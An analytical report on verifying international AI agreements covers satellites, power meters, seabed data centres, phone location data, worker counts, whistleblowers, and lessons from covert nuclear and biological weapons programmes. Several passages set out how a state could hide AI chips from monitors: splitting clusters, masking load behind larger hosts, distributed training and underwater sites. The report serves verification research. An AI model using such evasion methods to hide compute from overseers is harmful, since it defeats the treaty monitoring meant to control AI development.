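Two MIRI documents seem to disagree about whether to rely on spotting data centres or tracking chips. Scher and colleagues write that data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are visible from space because of their size, substations and heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier report, argues for tracking chips, because a state that already had them could probably hide clusters of 5,000.

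If 100,000 AI chips were split among twenty clusters, each cluster would use about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The clusters' power supply would not stand out, since there were already about 500 data centres above ten megawatts worldwide and most data centres do no AI work. Searching all these data centres would also annoy governments that use some of them for classified networks.

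The draft treaty also depends on tracking chips, and it shares an author, Aaron Scher, with the earlier report. It rates satellites as very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and useless at 100, but rates supply-chain records as very useful to foreign verifiers at every size down to 16. Its timetable also depends on cluster size, with governments registering the largest clusters on the first day and the smallest over two years. A state that is trying to hide can choose how large its clusters are, so the earlier report's preference for tracking chips seems right for that case. Satellites would still be useful because they would force the state to split up its chips.

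Splitting up the chips makes it harder for them to train a model together. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results continuously, which requires very fast connections inside one building. In *distributed training*, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only after many steps, so an internet connection may be enough. Each site needs enough memory for a full copy, and the run takes somewhat more computing. According to the earlier MIRI report, a state would probably accept a penalty of, say, 30% to keep the run secret.

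Running robots is much easier to split across sites than training the model that controls them, because any site with a copy of the finished model can answer any robot's request. A programme that had bought or copied a trained model could therefore spread its computing across several sites without distributed training.

### Looking for small clusters through the power grid

Small clusters may still be detectable if the searcher can read the electricity meters. Parshall considers clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. An ordinary business closes in the evening, so its average demand is about half its peak. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six typically averaged more than 90% of their peak. A cluster on its own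 meter would therefore be easy to pick out.

Utilities already find loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at up to 4,000 sites that each used 20–40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, narrowed its search by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and theft fell by more than 80%.

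A careful operator would hide its chips' power use by connecting them to the electricity supply of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, or the extra load would be noticeable. Under that assumption, about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips, but fewer than 1,000 could hide 2,048. A cluster of 20,000 chips would draw 32 megawatts, and only about fifty sites could hide it, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories.

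Random inspections could find these hidden clusters. If *k* of *N* possible hosts conceal chips, the chance that *n* inspections all miss is about (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ. Reducing that chance to 5% takes roughly 3*N*/*k* inspections. A large training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 of the smallest clusters over two years, so inspectors would need to make about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Dividing the chips among more sites gives the operator more possible hosts, but it also gives inspectors more chances to find one. A smaller run is harder to catch. A run with a tenth of the computing would need only 13 clusters, and catching it would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

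These numbers assume that nobody has tampered with the meters, that inspectors have a legal right to enter buildings and that they never overlook a cluster. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power. The method is therefore much better suited to a government looking for a company's hidden cluster than to foreign analysts looking for a government's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that inspections for undeclared clusters become less effective as AI development spreads over many small sites, but that records of who holds each chip and reports from whistleblowers would still work.

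### Data centres on the seabed

A builder could also put its chips under water, where cameras and radar could not detect them once they were running. Companies have tried this on a small scale. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan.

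*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Power and cooling would be manageable. Maintenance would be the main obstacle, because large training runs often break down. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and many such faults need someone to replug or clean a cable.

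A sensor within about 5–20 kilometres might pick up the 100 or 120 hertz hum of the site's transformers. Coastal states control the first 22 kilometres of sea, so placing a sensor that close would usually mean trespassing. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms make the same hum, so the sensor alone would not identify the source.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that a large site needs, and most carry transponders that anyone can track. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels. According to the study, this makes the route less likely than a data centre underground or inside an ordinary industrial building. Breakdowns would disrupt a site that only ran robots less than one that trained models, because other capsules could take over a failed one's work, but the site would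 still need the cable.

### The 100-megawatt data centre

Counting chips would probably not expose the reference case currently. Its 100,000 H100-equivalents are 0.5% of the 20.2 million in the tally and about a tenth of the million that may have no known owner. A single diversion as large as the alleged Supermicro scheme would supply the whole data centre. Counting would work better if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, because the programme would then have to rely on chips already in circulation, which soon become old and inefficient.

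The builder's main choice in hiding the building would be how many sites to use. The table shows the 100 megawatts split equally among the sites, with descriptions from *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Sites | H100-equivalents at each | Power at each | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 MW | very large cooling plant and substation |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building |
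| 100 | 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like those of a hospital |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites would probably find the single site and might well find some of the ten. According to the study, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, though it may not be impossible. Hiding its 100-megawatt load behind one five times as large would also be hard, because the host would have to use 500 megawatts, as a big aluminium smelter does. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter, though to look for any secretly converted into a data centre rather than any masking a data centre's power use.

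A government with access to its own country's meters and buildings would have an advantage even against small sites. At Parshall's rates, 100 megawatts would run about 30 clusters of 2,048 chips, and fewer than 100 random inspections of possible hosts in the United States would give a 95% chance of finding one. The same power would supply about 3,800 sites with 16 chips each, and it would take about 180 inspections to have the same chance of finding one.

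The data centre would be harder to hide if it grew with the fleet. Keeping one H100-equivalent per robot would require 3.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of year five, about 15% of the world total. Power use would grow more slowly than computing capacity, because chips have been getting about 1.6 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the newest chips could do the work with roughly 470 megawatts instead of 3,100. But to save that power, the builder would have to keep buying the latest chips, which governments watch most closely.

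A state might not need to hide the building. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above ten megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and many more have opened since. A state-owned cloud company could announce a 100-megawatt site, serve ordinary customers with part of it and run robots with the rest. Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a data centre, even when it has measured the site well. The programme could also rent computing power abroad, which American rules generally allow Chinese customers to do. Renting would leave no chips or building to find at home, but a foreign company would hold the usage records and could switch the service off.

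## Workers, whistleblowers and other human traces

Secret factories have usually needed a lot of workers, who commute, rent flats, carry phones and talk. Analysts can find some of the traces these workers leave in data that anyone can buy, but they learn of others only if an insider decides to speak. A covert automated buildup would leave fewer traces of both kinds because it would employ fewer people.

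### Counting phones at arms plants

Many phone apps record the phone's location, and brokers sell the records, usually without names. An analyst can draw a boundary around a factory on a map and count the phones inside it each day. A phone's overnight location suggests where its owner lives, and its hours at the factory suggest which shift the owner works.

In 2025 *The Economist* tracked Russia's arms plants using mostly commercial data, including counts of phones and other devices. The data covered perhaps 2–10% of the devices present, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the study, *Russia ramps up weapons production*. Activity at the Omsk tank plant, which refurbishes old T-80s around the clock, rose slightly before the invasion of Ukraine, fell back, then climbed sharply and has been particularly high since mid-2023. Uralvagonzavod, Russia's largest tank maker, was much busier in 2024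 than in 2023. The drone factory at Yelabuga and the nearby airport also became busier.

Suppose 10,000 people work at a plant and location data cover 5% of their phones. An analyst would count about 500 phones, and chance would typically change that by about 22, or 4%, so a rise of a fifth would be obvious. At a plant with 300 workers, the count would be 15, and chance would typically change it by about a quarter. Changes in coverage are a bigger problem. If a popular app starts selling its data and coverage rises from 5% to 6%, the count rises by a fifth even if the plant has hired nobody. Comparing the plant with the rest of the town partly corrects for this. But if coverage could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, 500 phones could mean 5,000 to 25,000 workers, so the data show trends much more reliably than headcounts.

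The study's most detailed example is Biysk, a Siberian town that makes oleum, a concentrated form of sulphuric acid that explosives makers need. In 2023 average daily traffic between its residential districts and its chemical plants rose by 19%. The time people spent in one place rose by 32% during the hours of the second and third shifts. New groups of runners and cyclists appeared near the plants on the exercise-tracking app Strava, and rents rose by 21% in a year. Rents can rise for many reasons, but the increase during the second and third shifts is hard to explain without more production.

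The evidence from Luga, another Russian town in the study, is more ambiguous. According to United24 Media, the number of people around its industrial zones increased significantly and activity rose between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Russia was also forming a new army division there, so soldiers' phones may account for some of the increase.

*The Economist* studied plants whose business was already known. Someone searching for an unknown factory would have to look for unexplained clusters of phones, and every new distribution warehouse would produce one. A strict employer could also make its staff leave their phones at home.

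### Dormitories and recruitment

Worker housing is hard to hide. At Yelabuga, builders finished seven residential buildings in 2022 and eight more in 2023. In February or March 2025, they started two much larger projects, which may eventually total 78 buildings. Bermudez and colleagues think these may have been an early sign of a recruitment drive that Ukraine's military intelligence described that November. The agency said Russia was short of workers and planned to bring in about 12,000 North Koreans by the end of the year, for shifts of at least 12 hours at about $2.50 an hour.

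That claim comes from a country at war with Russia, and satellite images cannot show who lives in the buildings. The size of the housing is much firmer evidence that the zone needed more workers than the area could supply. Housing of that size would be weaker evidence in China, where factory dormitories are common.

If the housing were full and all 20,000 residents made drones, the reported output of 5,500 a month would be 3.3 drones per worker per year. At that rate, the reference case would need about 30,000 workers in its first year and 240,000 in its fourth. Humanoid robots are more complicated than these drones, so a factory that relied as much on human labour would probably need more workers.

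Recruitment also leaves records. The Kyiv Independent found that the Votkinsk missile plant hired additional staff during its expansion in 2023 and 2024. Job advertisements can reveal more than buildings because they list the skills employers want. Open recruitment of drone makers contradicted the cover story of the converted shopping centre in Izhevsk.

Personnel files can leak in bulk. Hacktivists have compiled dossiers on 1.2 million employees of Russia's defence industry, with passport data, phone numbers and email addresses, according to Euromaidan Press' *From Kalashnikov's engineers to Kamov's designers*. They also published a map of 6,088 enterprises, of which 3,798 were not under international sanctions. A foreign intelligence service could use such files to learn where people work and whom to approach. But a hidden programme could keep its staff off lists of arms workers by employing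 them through an ordinary robot company.

### Who still works in a lights-out factory

Xiaomi's smartphone factory in Beijing's Changping district is one of the best-known lights-out plants. It covers 81,000 square metres and can make 10 million phones a year on 11 lines, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Tech Enabling China's 'Dark Factories'*. At Yelabuga's density of about ten square metres per worker, it would hold about 8,000 people. New Atlas describes a video of a few people in gowns and caps in a control room the company calls a war room.

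The company says it has automated all the "key processes", so people may still do the others. It also began retraining assembly workers as robotics technicians in 2024, so a factory that automates may not need to advertise for technicians. Phone production is also easy to automate, since the factory makes millions of small, nearly identical phones. A factory building robots whose design changed every few months would probably need more people.

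In September 2026 Xinhua reporters visited a lights-out workshop at Shenyang Machine Tool at ten at night and saw almost nobody. Driverless carts brought parts to more than ten large machining centres, where robotic arms clamped them in place. A manager said that one person used to tend one or two machines and load them by hand, and that the automated line had raised productivity by 50%. If that means output per worker, the workshop would still need about two-thirds as many people for the same output. Its AI cameras also check for people smoking, so some people evidently still come in.

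At an ore-processing plant that the reporters visited, staff run everything from a control centre two kilometres away. Phone data would place these workers in an office and wouldn't link them to the plant. Sparse staffing is also becoming less unusual. China has more than 56,000 officially recognised "basic" smart factories, though the label doesn't mean that a factory runs without people.

Several kinds of job would remain in a highly automated programme, at least at first:

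- **Construction.** A very large AI data centre, such as the one at Abilene in Texas, takes a few thousand construction workers and around two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The reference case's data centre is much smaller, but the programme would also have to build its factories before it had robots to help.
- **Maintenance.** Zitz (2026), in *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, argues that automation shifts demand from machine operators to skilled technicians and trainers.
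- **Logistics.** Driverless carts can move parts around a hall, but lorries on public roads mostly still have drivers, who know where they collected a load and where they left it.
- **Engineering.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably omit many others, such as the people who built and maintained the data centres. A programme that bought or copied its AI model would need fewer engineers.

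### How many people would know of the reference case

A rough estimate of the first-year workforce starts from the 380,000 square metres of new halls the programme must build for its second year. If a simple steel hall takes ten hours of labour per square metre, that is 3.8 million hours, or about 1,900 people working full time for a year. The estimate also assumes 300 technicians for every plant with Yelabuga's output, and about as many engineers and managers as Meta listed for Llama 3. The other figures are guesses.

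| Work in the first year | People | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Building robot factories | 1,900 | the size and layout of one site |
| Running and repairing the plants | 450 | what a plant makes, and how much |
| Operating the data centre | 100 | the number and type of chips |
| Engineering, purchasing and management | 500 | for a few of them, the whole programme |
| Driving and guarding | 250 | where goods come from and go |

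That is about 3,200 people. The permanent staff would number 1,300, less than a twentieth of the workforce that Yelabuga's rate would imply. Most of the 3,200 could believe they worked for an ordinary robot company, but perhaps a hundred would have to understand the whole programme.

These numbers would stay small only if robots did most of the construction and much of the repair work, as well as assembly. If people did the construction, building the roughly three million square metres of robot factories needed for year five would take about 15,000 workers in year four. If every new robot also needed a new workplace, building those would take another 80,000.

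Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance per year of telling an outsider something important. With 30,000 employees, somebody would almost certainly talk within a year. With 1,300 employees, the chance is 73%, and with 100 it is about 10%, rising to 39% over five years. If careful vetting cuts each person's chance to one in ten thousand, the five-year chance with 100 employees falls to 5%.

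The rates are invented, and people's decisions are not independent, since one dismissal or scandal can lead several to talk at once. Past leaks can't supply reliable rates either, because, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out, the public never learns of secrets that are kept well enough. The calculation still shows why automation matters so much here. Automation reduces the number of people who could talk, which also makes it practical to choose and watch each of them carefully.

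### Whistleblowers and spies

A single purchasing manager could reveal what a robot factory is for, which satellite images and trade records often can't. Proposals for international AI agreements therefore give human sources a large role. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to enforce limits on AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes using human sources as highly feasible within a year.

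One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But an employee who reports a company to an American regulator takes a far smaller risk than one who exposes a state's secret programme. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

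The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers asylum, safe travel and secure reporting channels. It would also void non-disclosure agreements that cover violations, and protect contractors and suppliers as well as employees. The asylum provision has American precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. The treaty would not pay whistleblowers, because governments might see that as bribing their citizens to betray them.

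A potential whistleblower in a surveillance state may have no safe way to send a message, even by encrypted email, because somebody may have tampered with the computer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office that inspectors control. Everybody would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody with something to report stood out. Inspectors would show each employee parts of the company's declaration and ask whether they matched what the employee knew. An employee unaware of any violation could still expose one, for example by remembering a building that the declaration left out. Inspectors could discourage false reports by paying only for reports they could confirm independently.

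Inspectors can summon the staff of companies that have declared themselves, but not the staff of a factory they have never heard of. These proposals were also written for AI chips and research. A technician at the reference case's data centre would have something to report, because the site would far exceed the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips, but a worker in a robot factory might see nothing illegal.

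Spies don't depend on the host's cooperation. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), former CIA officer Thomas Mulligan expects them to become more valuable as AI makes satellite analysis cheap for everyone and fills electronic channels with forgeries. For example, an agent can tell which of many intercepted calls were real. But he also expects AI-run cameras and drones to make meetings with agents more dangerous, and language models to help impostors invent careers and documents. Someone who offered to reveal a hidden robot factory might have made it up, so an intelligence service would want to check the story against images or customs records.

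### A smaller workforce that leaks less

Mulligan concedes that human intelligence is worth less, other things being equal, when fewer people have access to secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges the same problem and adds that a violator could confine the work to a small, well-vetted group and keep them under surveillance. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Checking a few hundred would be far easier. Mulligan expects AI tools to be used to track spies, and the same tools could track a programme's own staff. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

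The objection is strong, but it applies mainly to people inside the programme, and hiding the programme better can involve more outsiders. A builder that put its data centre on the seabed might have to hire one of the few companies that have done such work. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* notes that an underground data centre would be much easier to maintain than an underwater one. It would still need people to dig and equip the tunnels.

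*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also raises the possibility of AI whistleblowers. An agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A builder could remove this training, but the people who removed it would know what it was for. The idea depends on an agreement that does not exist, and on AI systems that can distinguish a factory that violates it from one that is legitimately confidential.

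Suppliers' employees are harder to avoid. Sales staff at the few companies that make planetary gearboxes might know the buyer only as a trading firm, but they would know that someone was ordering enough of them for 100,000 robots.

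## What secret weapons programmes revealed and hid

States have hidden weapons plants since the 1940s, and historians can now check what foreign analysts believed at the time against evidence from defectors, inspectors and opened archives. These programmes are the best record of how well a government can conceal industry, but the record is biased because it omits plants that nobody ever found.

### Finding the Soviet atomic plants

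According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, American intelligence had correctly identified every centre where the Soviet Union made plutonium or enriched uranium by 1965. It had also found the warhead laboratory at Sarov and two plants that assembled warheads. These sites were conspicuous. Sarov's restricted area alone covered 232 square kilometres, and the enrichment plants used so much electricity that the CIA could estimate their power supply partly from a magazine photograph.

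Sites without distinct signatures seem to have escaped notice. Bukharin thinks it is unclear whether the CIA knew in the 1960s about the institutes and factories that worked on the non-nuclear parts of warheads. The institutes and factories were in Moscow, Yekaterinburg, Novosibirsk and Nizhny Novgorod, large cities full of other factories. A robot factory would have more in common with these sites than with a plutonium reactor.

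Soviet planners chose at least one site partly to hide a signature. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the atomic project's scientific director, warned that the cooling towers of the first plutonium plant would give off conspicuous steam, especially in winter. He proposed moving the plant to Lake Kyzyltash in the Urals, whose water could cool it without towers. When others objected that a lake would help foreign pilots find their way, Kurchatov replied that the area was full of lakes of much the same shape.

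The authorities also isolated the people who knew about the plants. In late 1947 more than 20,000 prisoners were working at the plutonium complex, and prisoners who finished such jobs served out their sentences in remote camps. Residents of the closed towns could not telephone friends outside. In the 1950s, when the rules relaxed a little, workers earned a bonus of half a month's pay for spending their holidays in town. Even so, German scientists who had worked for the project gave the West much of its first information about it. The Soviet Union had to control tens of thousands of people, while the reference case would have a permanent staff of about 1,300.

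One of the Americans' earliest leads was an unusual material, calcium metal. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant had begun making 500 kilograms of it a day for the Soviet Union. Calcium can be used to turn uranium compounds into metal for reactors, but because it also has ordinary uses, the analysts set out to measure the baseline, as one of them recalls (Lowenhaupt, *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*).

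They learned that wartime Bitterfeld had made about five tonnes a month of fairly pure calcium for radio valves and about 20 tonnes a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. American firms made only three to five tonnes of the metal a year for non-atomic uses. The Soviet order was for 30 tonnes a month, which the plant had to distil because traces of elements such as boron would stop a reactor from working. No known industry needed that much calcium of that purity.

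Tracing the calcium to its destination took about eight months. Reports variously named Zaporozhe, Leningrad, Kiev and other places. A postmark, a traveller's account and a report of three railway wagons of uranium ore pointed to Elektrostal, a steel town east of Moscow. A source inside the Bitterfeld works then supplied papers for three wagons of calcium that had left for Elektrostal in July 1947.

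The analysts had found the uranium plant, but they misjudged the programme. The calcium order implied two large reactors, but the analysts believed the Soviet Union lacked the uranium to supply them. In June 1947 they concluded that a Soviet bomb before January 1950 was impossible, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Lowenhaupt admits that nobody had considered that the Soviet planners might know their own uranium supply better than the Americans did.

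Output remained hard to estimate even at known sites. By 1965 the Americans had fairly accurate figures for the power going into the enrichment plants, but they did not know how efficiently the plants used it, so their estimates of enriched uranium production were very uncertain.

### How centrifuges erased a signature

Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90%. In gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. One pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to the heavier uranium-238 by at most 0.4%, so reaching 90% takes at least 1,800 passes. Compressing the gas again for every pass uses an enormous amount of power, which ends up as heat.

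A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Each machine separates the heavier and lighter molecules far better than a diffusion barrier does, so reaching weapons grade takes only 30–40 stages, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008).

Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), comparing two kinds of enrichment plant. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 18 hectares under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school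 cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

According to Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, a thousand centrifuges of a Pakistani design could make 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year, using about 200 kilowatts and 500 square metres. Oak Ridge made much more uranium than this, so it is fairer to compare the electricity needed for the same output, of which centrifuges use about a fiftieth as much (Boyer 2014, *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*).

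The heat signature shrinks in about the same proportion. Wood and colleagues give roughly 10,000 watts per square metre for a diffusion plant and 160 for a typical centrifuge plant, which is about the same as a building that serves food. They conclude that infrared images cannot identify centrifuge plants. The reference case's data centre, at 5,000 watts per square metre, would therefore look like a diffusion plant in infrared images, while its robot factories, at about 100, would look more like centrifuge plants.

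The Soviet Union was the first to benefit from centrifuges. It started a pilot plant at Novouralsk in 1957, had part of a much larger one running by 1962 and finished it in 1964. In an estimate that year, American intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely because the Soviet diffusion plants were so large. The CIA knew Novouralsk as Verkh-Neyvinsk and had estimated its power supply to within about 10% five years earlier.

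Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on Soviet centrifuges as a prisoner, went home and patented a design in the West. Soviet officials considered it a Soviet invention but did not object, because a complaint would have revealed their interest in centrifuges. A Soviet centrifuge designer quoted by Bukharin said the secret was kept for more than 30 years.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or restricted materials, and that detecting a secret programme would be "enormously difficult". In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the study, he says the technological barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks the remaining obstacle is running a research programme competently, which Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do. He favours reducing the threats and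 the desire for status that lead states to want the bomb.

Real programmes have taken much longer than the technology suggests, which gives outsiders more chances to notice them. Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 and tested its first full group of 164 linked machines in April 2006, according to Wood and colleagues. Iran and Iraq also relied on foreign suppliers, who could be traced or persuaded to talk. But a state can learn to do without foreign suppliers. MIT News reported that Kemp found evidence in public sources that North Korea may have got around import controls and built centrifuges itself.

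Researchers have looked for substitutes for the lost signatures. Air sampling works poorly on centrifuge plants because their pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6* (Kemp, 2008) suggested looking instead for the conversion plants that make the uranium hexafluoride gas fed to centrifuges. Gas that escapes from these plants reacts with moisture in the air, forming particles that drift downwind. Kemp wanted more research before judging whether the method was feasible.

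Habib considered radio emissions from the centrifuges' motors. Each motor acts as a small magnet whose field reverses thousands of times a second and falls to an eighth of its strength each time the distance doubles. Habib checked the model on a computer fan and compared the predicted signal with the natural radio noise from lightning. Instruments could detect a thousand unshielded centrifuges from one to two kilometres away. Ten millimetres of aluminium around the motors would cut that to about 150 metres at best, and 50 millimetres would cut it to less than ten metres. The method could help to check a suspected building but not to search a country.

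*Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, a 2016 review, found that nobody had deployed a robust environmental detection system for such programmes. The review attributed this to costs, limited detectors and simple countermeasures, and concluded that long-term verification of nuclear agreements would probably depend on other methods.

### What exposed the programmes, and when

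The table gives the start of work on five nuclear programmes and two biological ones, and the time that passed before outsiders exposed them.

| Programme | Work began | What exposed it | Exposed | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | soon after 1980 | defectors and inspectors after the Gulf War | 1991 | about 10 |
| Iran's enrichment, including Natanz | 1987; Natanz itself about 2001 | an Iranian opposition group | 2002 | 15; about 1 for Natanz |
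| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | between 2002 and 2007; accounts differ | Western intelligence agencies | 2009 | 2–7 |
| Syria's reactor | about 2001 | photographs from inside, which Israel obtained | 2007 | about 6 |
| North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon | 2009, by its own account | North Korea, which showed it to American visitors | 2010 | about 1.5 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973, for the civilian front | a defector | 1989 | about 16 |
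| Iraq's biological plant at Al Hakam | 1988 | inspectors' accounting of imports | 1995 | about 7 |

These dates are only approximate measures of secrecy. Intelligence agencies often know about a site before they say so, and American, British and French leaders had known about Fordow for some time when they announced it. The start of a programme also depends on how it is defined. North Korea took about 18 months to build the hall it showed in 2010, but reports that it was developing centrifuges went back to 2002. In September 2008, Wood and colleagues still wrote that no evidence of a North Korean enrichment plant had emerged.

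Iraq's nuclear programme surprised analysts most. In November 1990 American agencies thought that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear bomb until the late 1990s, because they had seen no formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several uranium enrichment methods at once, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry into intelligence on Iraq. Earlier international inspections had also missed the programme, although some of the work went on near buildings that inspectors visited.

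Informants or the host state itself provided the crucial evidence in most of these cases. Habib notes that satellites could photograph the construction site at Natanz, but an opposition group had to say where to look. In Syria, American analysts noticed the building before they knew it housed a reactor. Its builders had hidden the reactor's telltale outline inside a plain box and used river water for cooling to avoid needing a cooling tower. Photographs taken inside the building confirmed that it was a reactor.

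North Korea's plant was in a converted building at Yongbyon, one of the world's most closely watched nuclear sites. The visitors, who included a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw what they took to be about 2,000 centrifuges. Foreign satellites had photographed the building's new roof, but the roof gave no sign of the machines beneath it.

A robot buildup would pass through several generations in the time these programmes stayed hidden. At the reference case's growth rate, six years of secrecy would be enough time to make 6.3 million robots, and ten years would be enough to make more than 100 million.

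### Biological weapons plants

Biological weapons plants resemble robot factories more closely than nuclear weapons plants do, because their fermenters also have civilian uses. The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that openly made medicines and vaccines. Western governments had suspected secret work for years, but learned its scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

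Even a fatal accident was not conclusive evidence of a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city with a military biological plant. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Two years later an American-led team published a map showing that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

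Iraq told UN inspectors that its Al Hakam plant made animal feed. The inspectors visited it repeatedly from 1991 but could not show otherwise. They then compared Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, with its legitimate needs. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in the late 1980s, although its hospitals used well under a tonne a year, and it could not account for about 17 tonnes. It said that rioters had destroyed some of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk, with Al Hakam as a main production site, but still denied having put them into weapons. It admitted having done so in August, after Hussein Kamil, who had run its weapons programmes, defected.

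An analyst might try the same kind of material balance with robot gearboxes, but the inspectors in Iraq had two advantages. Ordinary demand for growth medium there was tiny, and they had the right to demand records. An analyst studying a robot maker in a large industrial country would have neither advantage to the same degree.

American analysts later made the opposite mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they believed that the country had mobile biological weapons plants. The WMD Commission found that nearly all of their information came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. Analysts trusted him partly because his story fitted what they already believed, and doubts raised before the war never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, as he prepared to present the case to the United Nations.

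### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had found a huge secret complex under a North Korean mountain. Officials believed it was the centre of an effort to revive the country's nuclear weapons programme (summarised in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998*, 1998). Satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging, about 15,000 according to a wire report (Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*). North Korea had agreed four years earlier to freeze its nuclear programme, so a hidden reactor would have broken the agreement.

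In 1989, satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines under construction at Kumchang-ri. Analysts then learned that the military unit building them had also built the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* (an alternative spelling), the heaps of excavated soil suggested a cavity large enough for a reactor or a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, and nearby dams could have supplied cooling water.

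All of these observations were real, but none was specific to nuclear work. A week after the first report, an American official said that the agencies had no positive identification. Experts at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had tentatively concluded that the tunnels might have an industrial or military purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons (Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998* (1998)). Underground construction was also unusually common in North Korea. Quinones pointed out in *North Korea's 'New' Nuclear Site* that the country puts all kinds of facilities underground, as he had seen on his visits, and urged the United States to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

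Public claims became more confident anyway. In October 1998 a South Korean opposition politician said that elite engineers, electric wiring and a dam proved the site was nuclear. He predicted that North Korea would soon be able to make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. Reports differed even on the site's location. Early stories placed it 25 miles north-east of Yongbyon, while *Kumchangni*, a Federation of American Scientists page, places it about 50 miles north-west.

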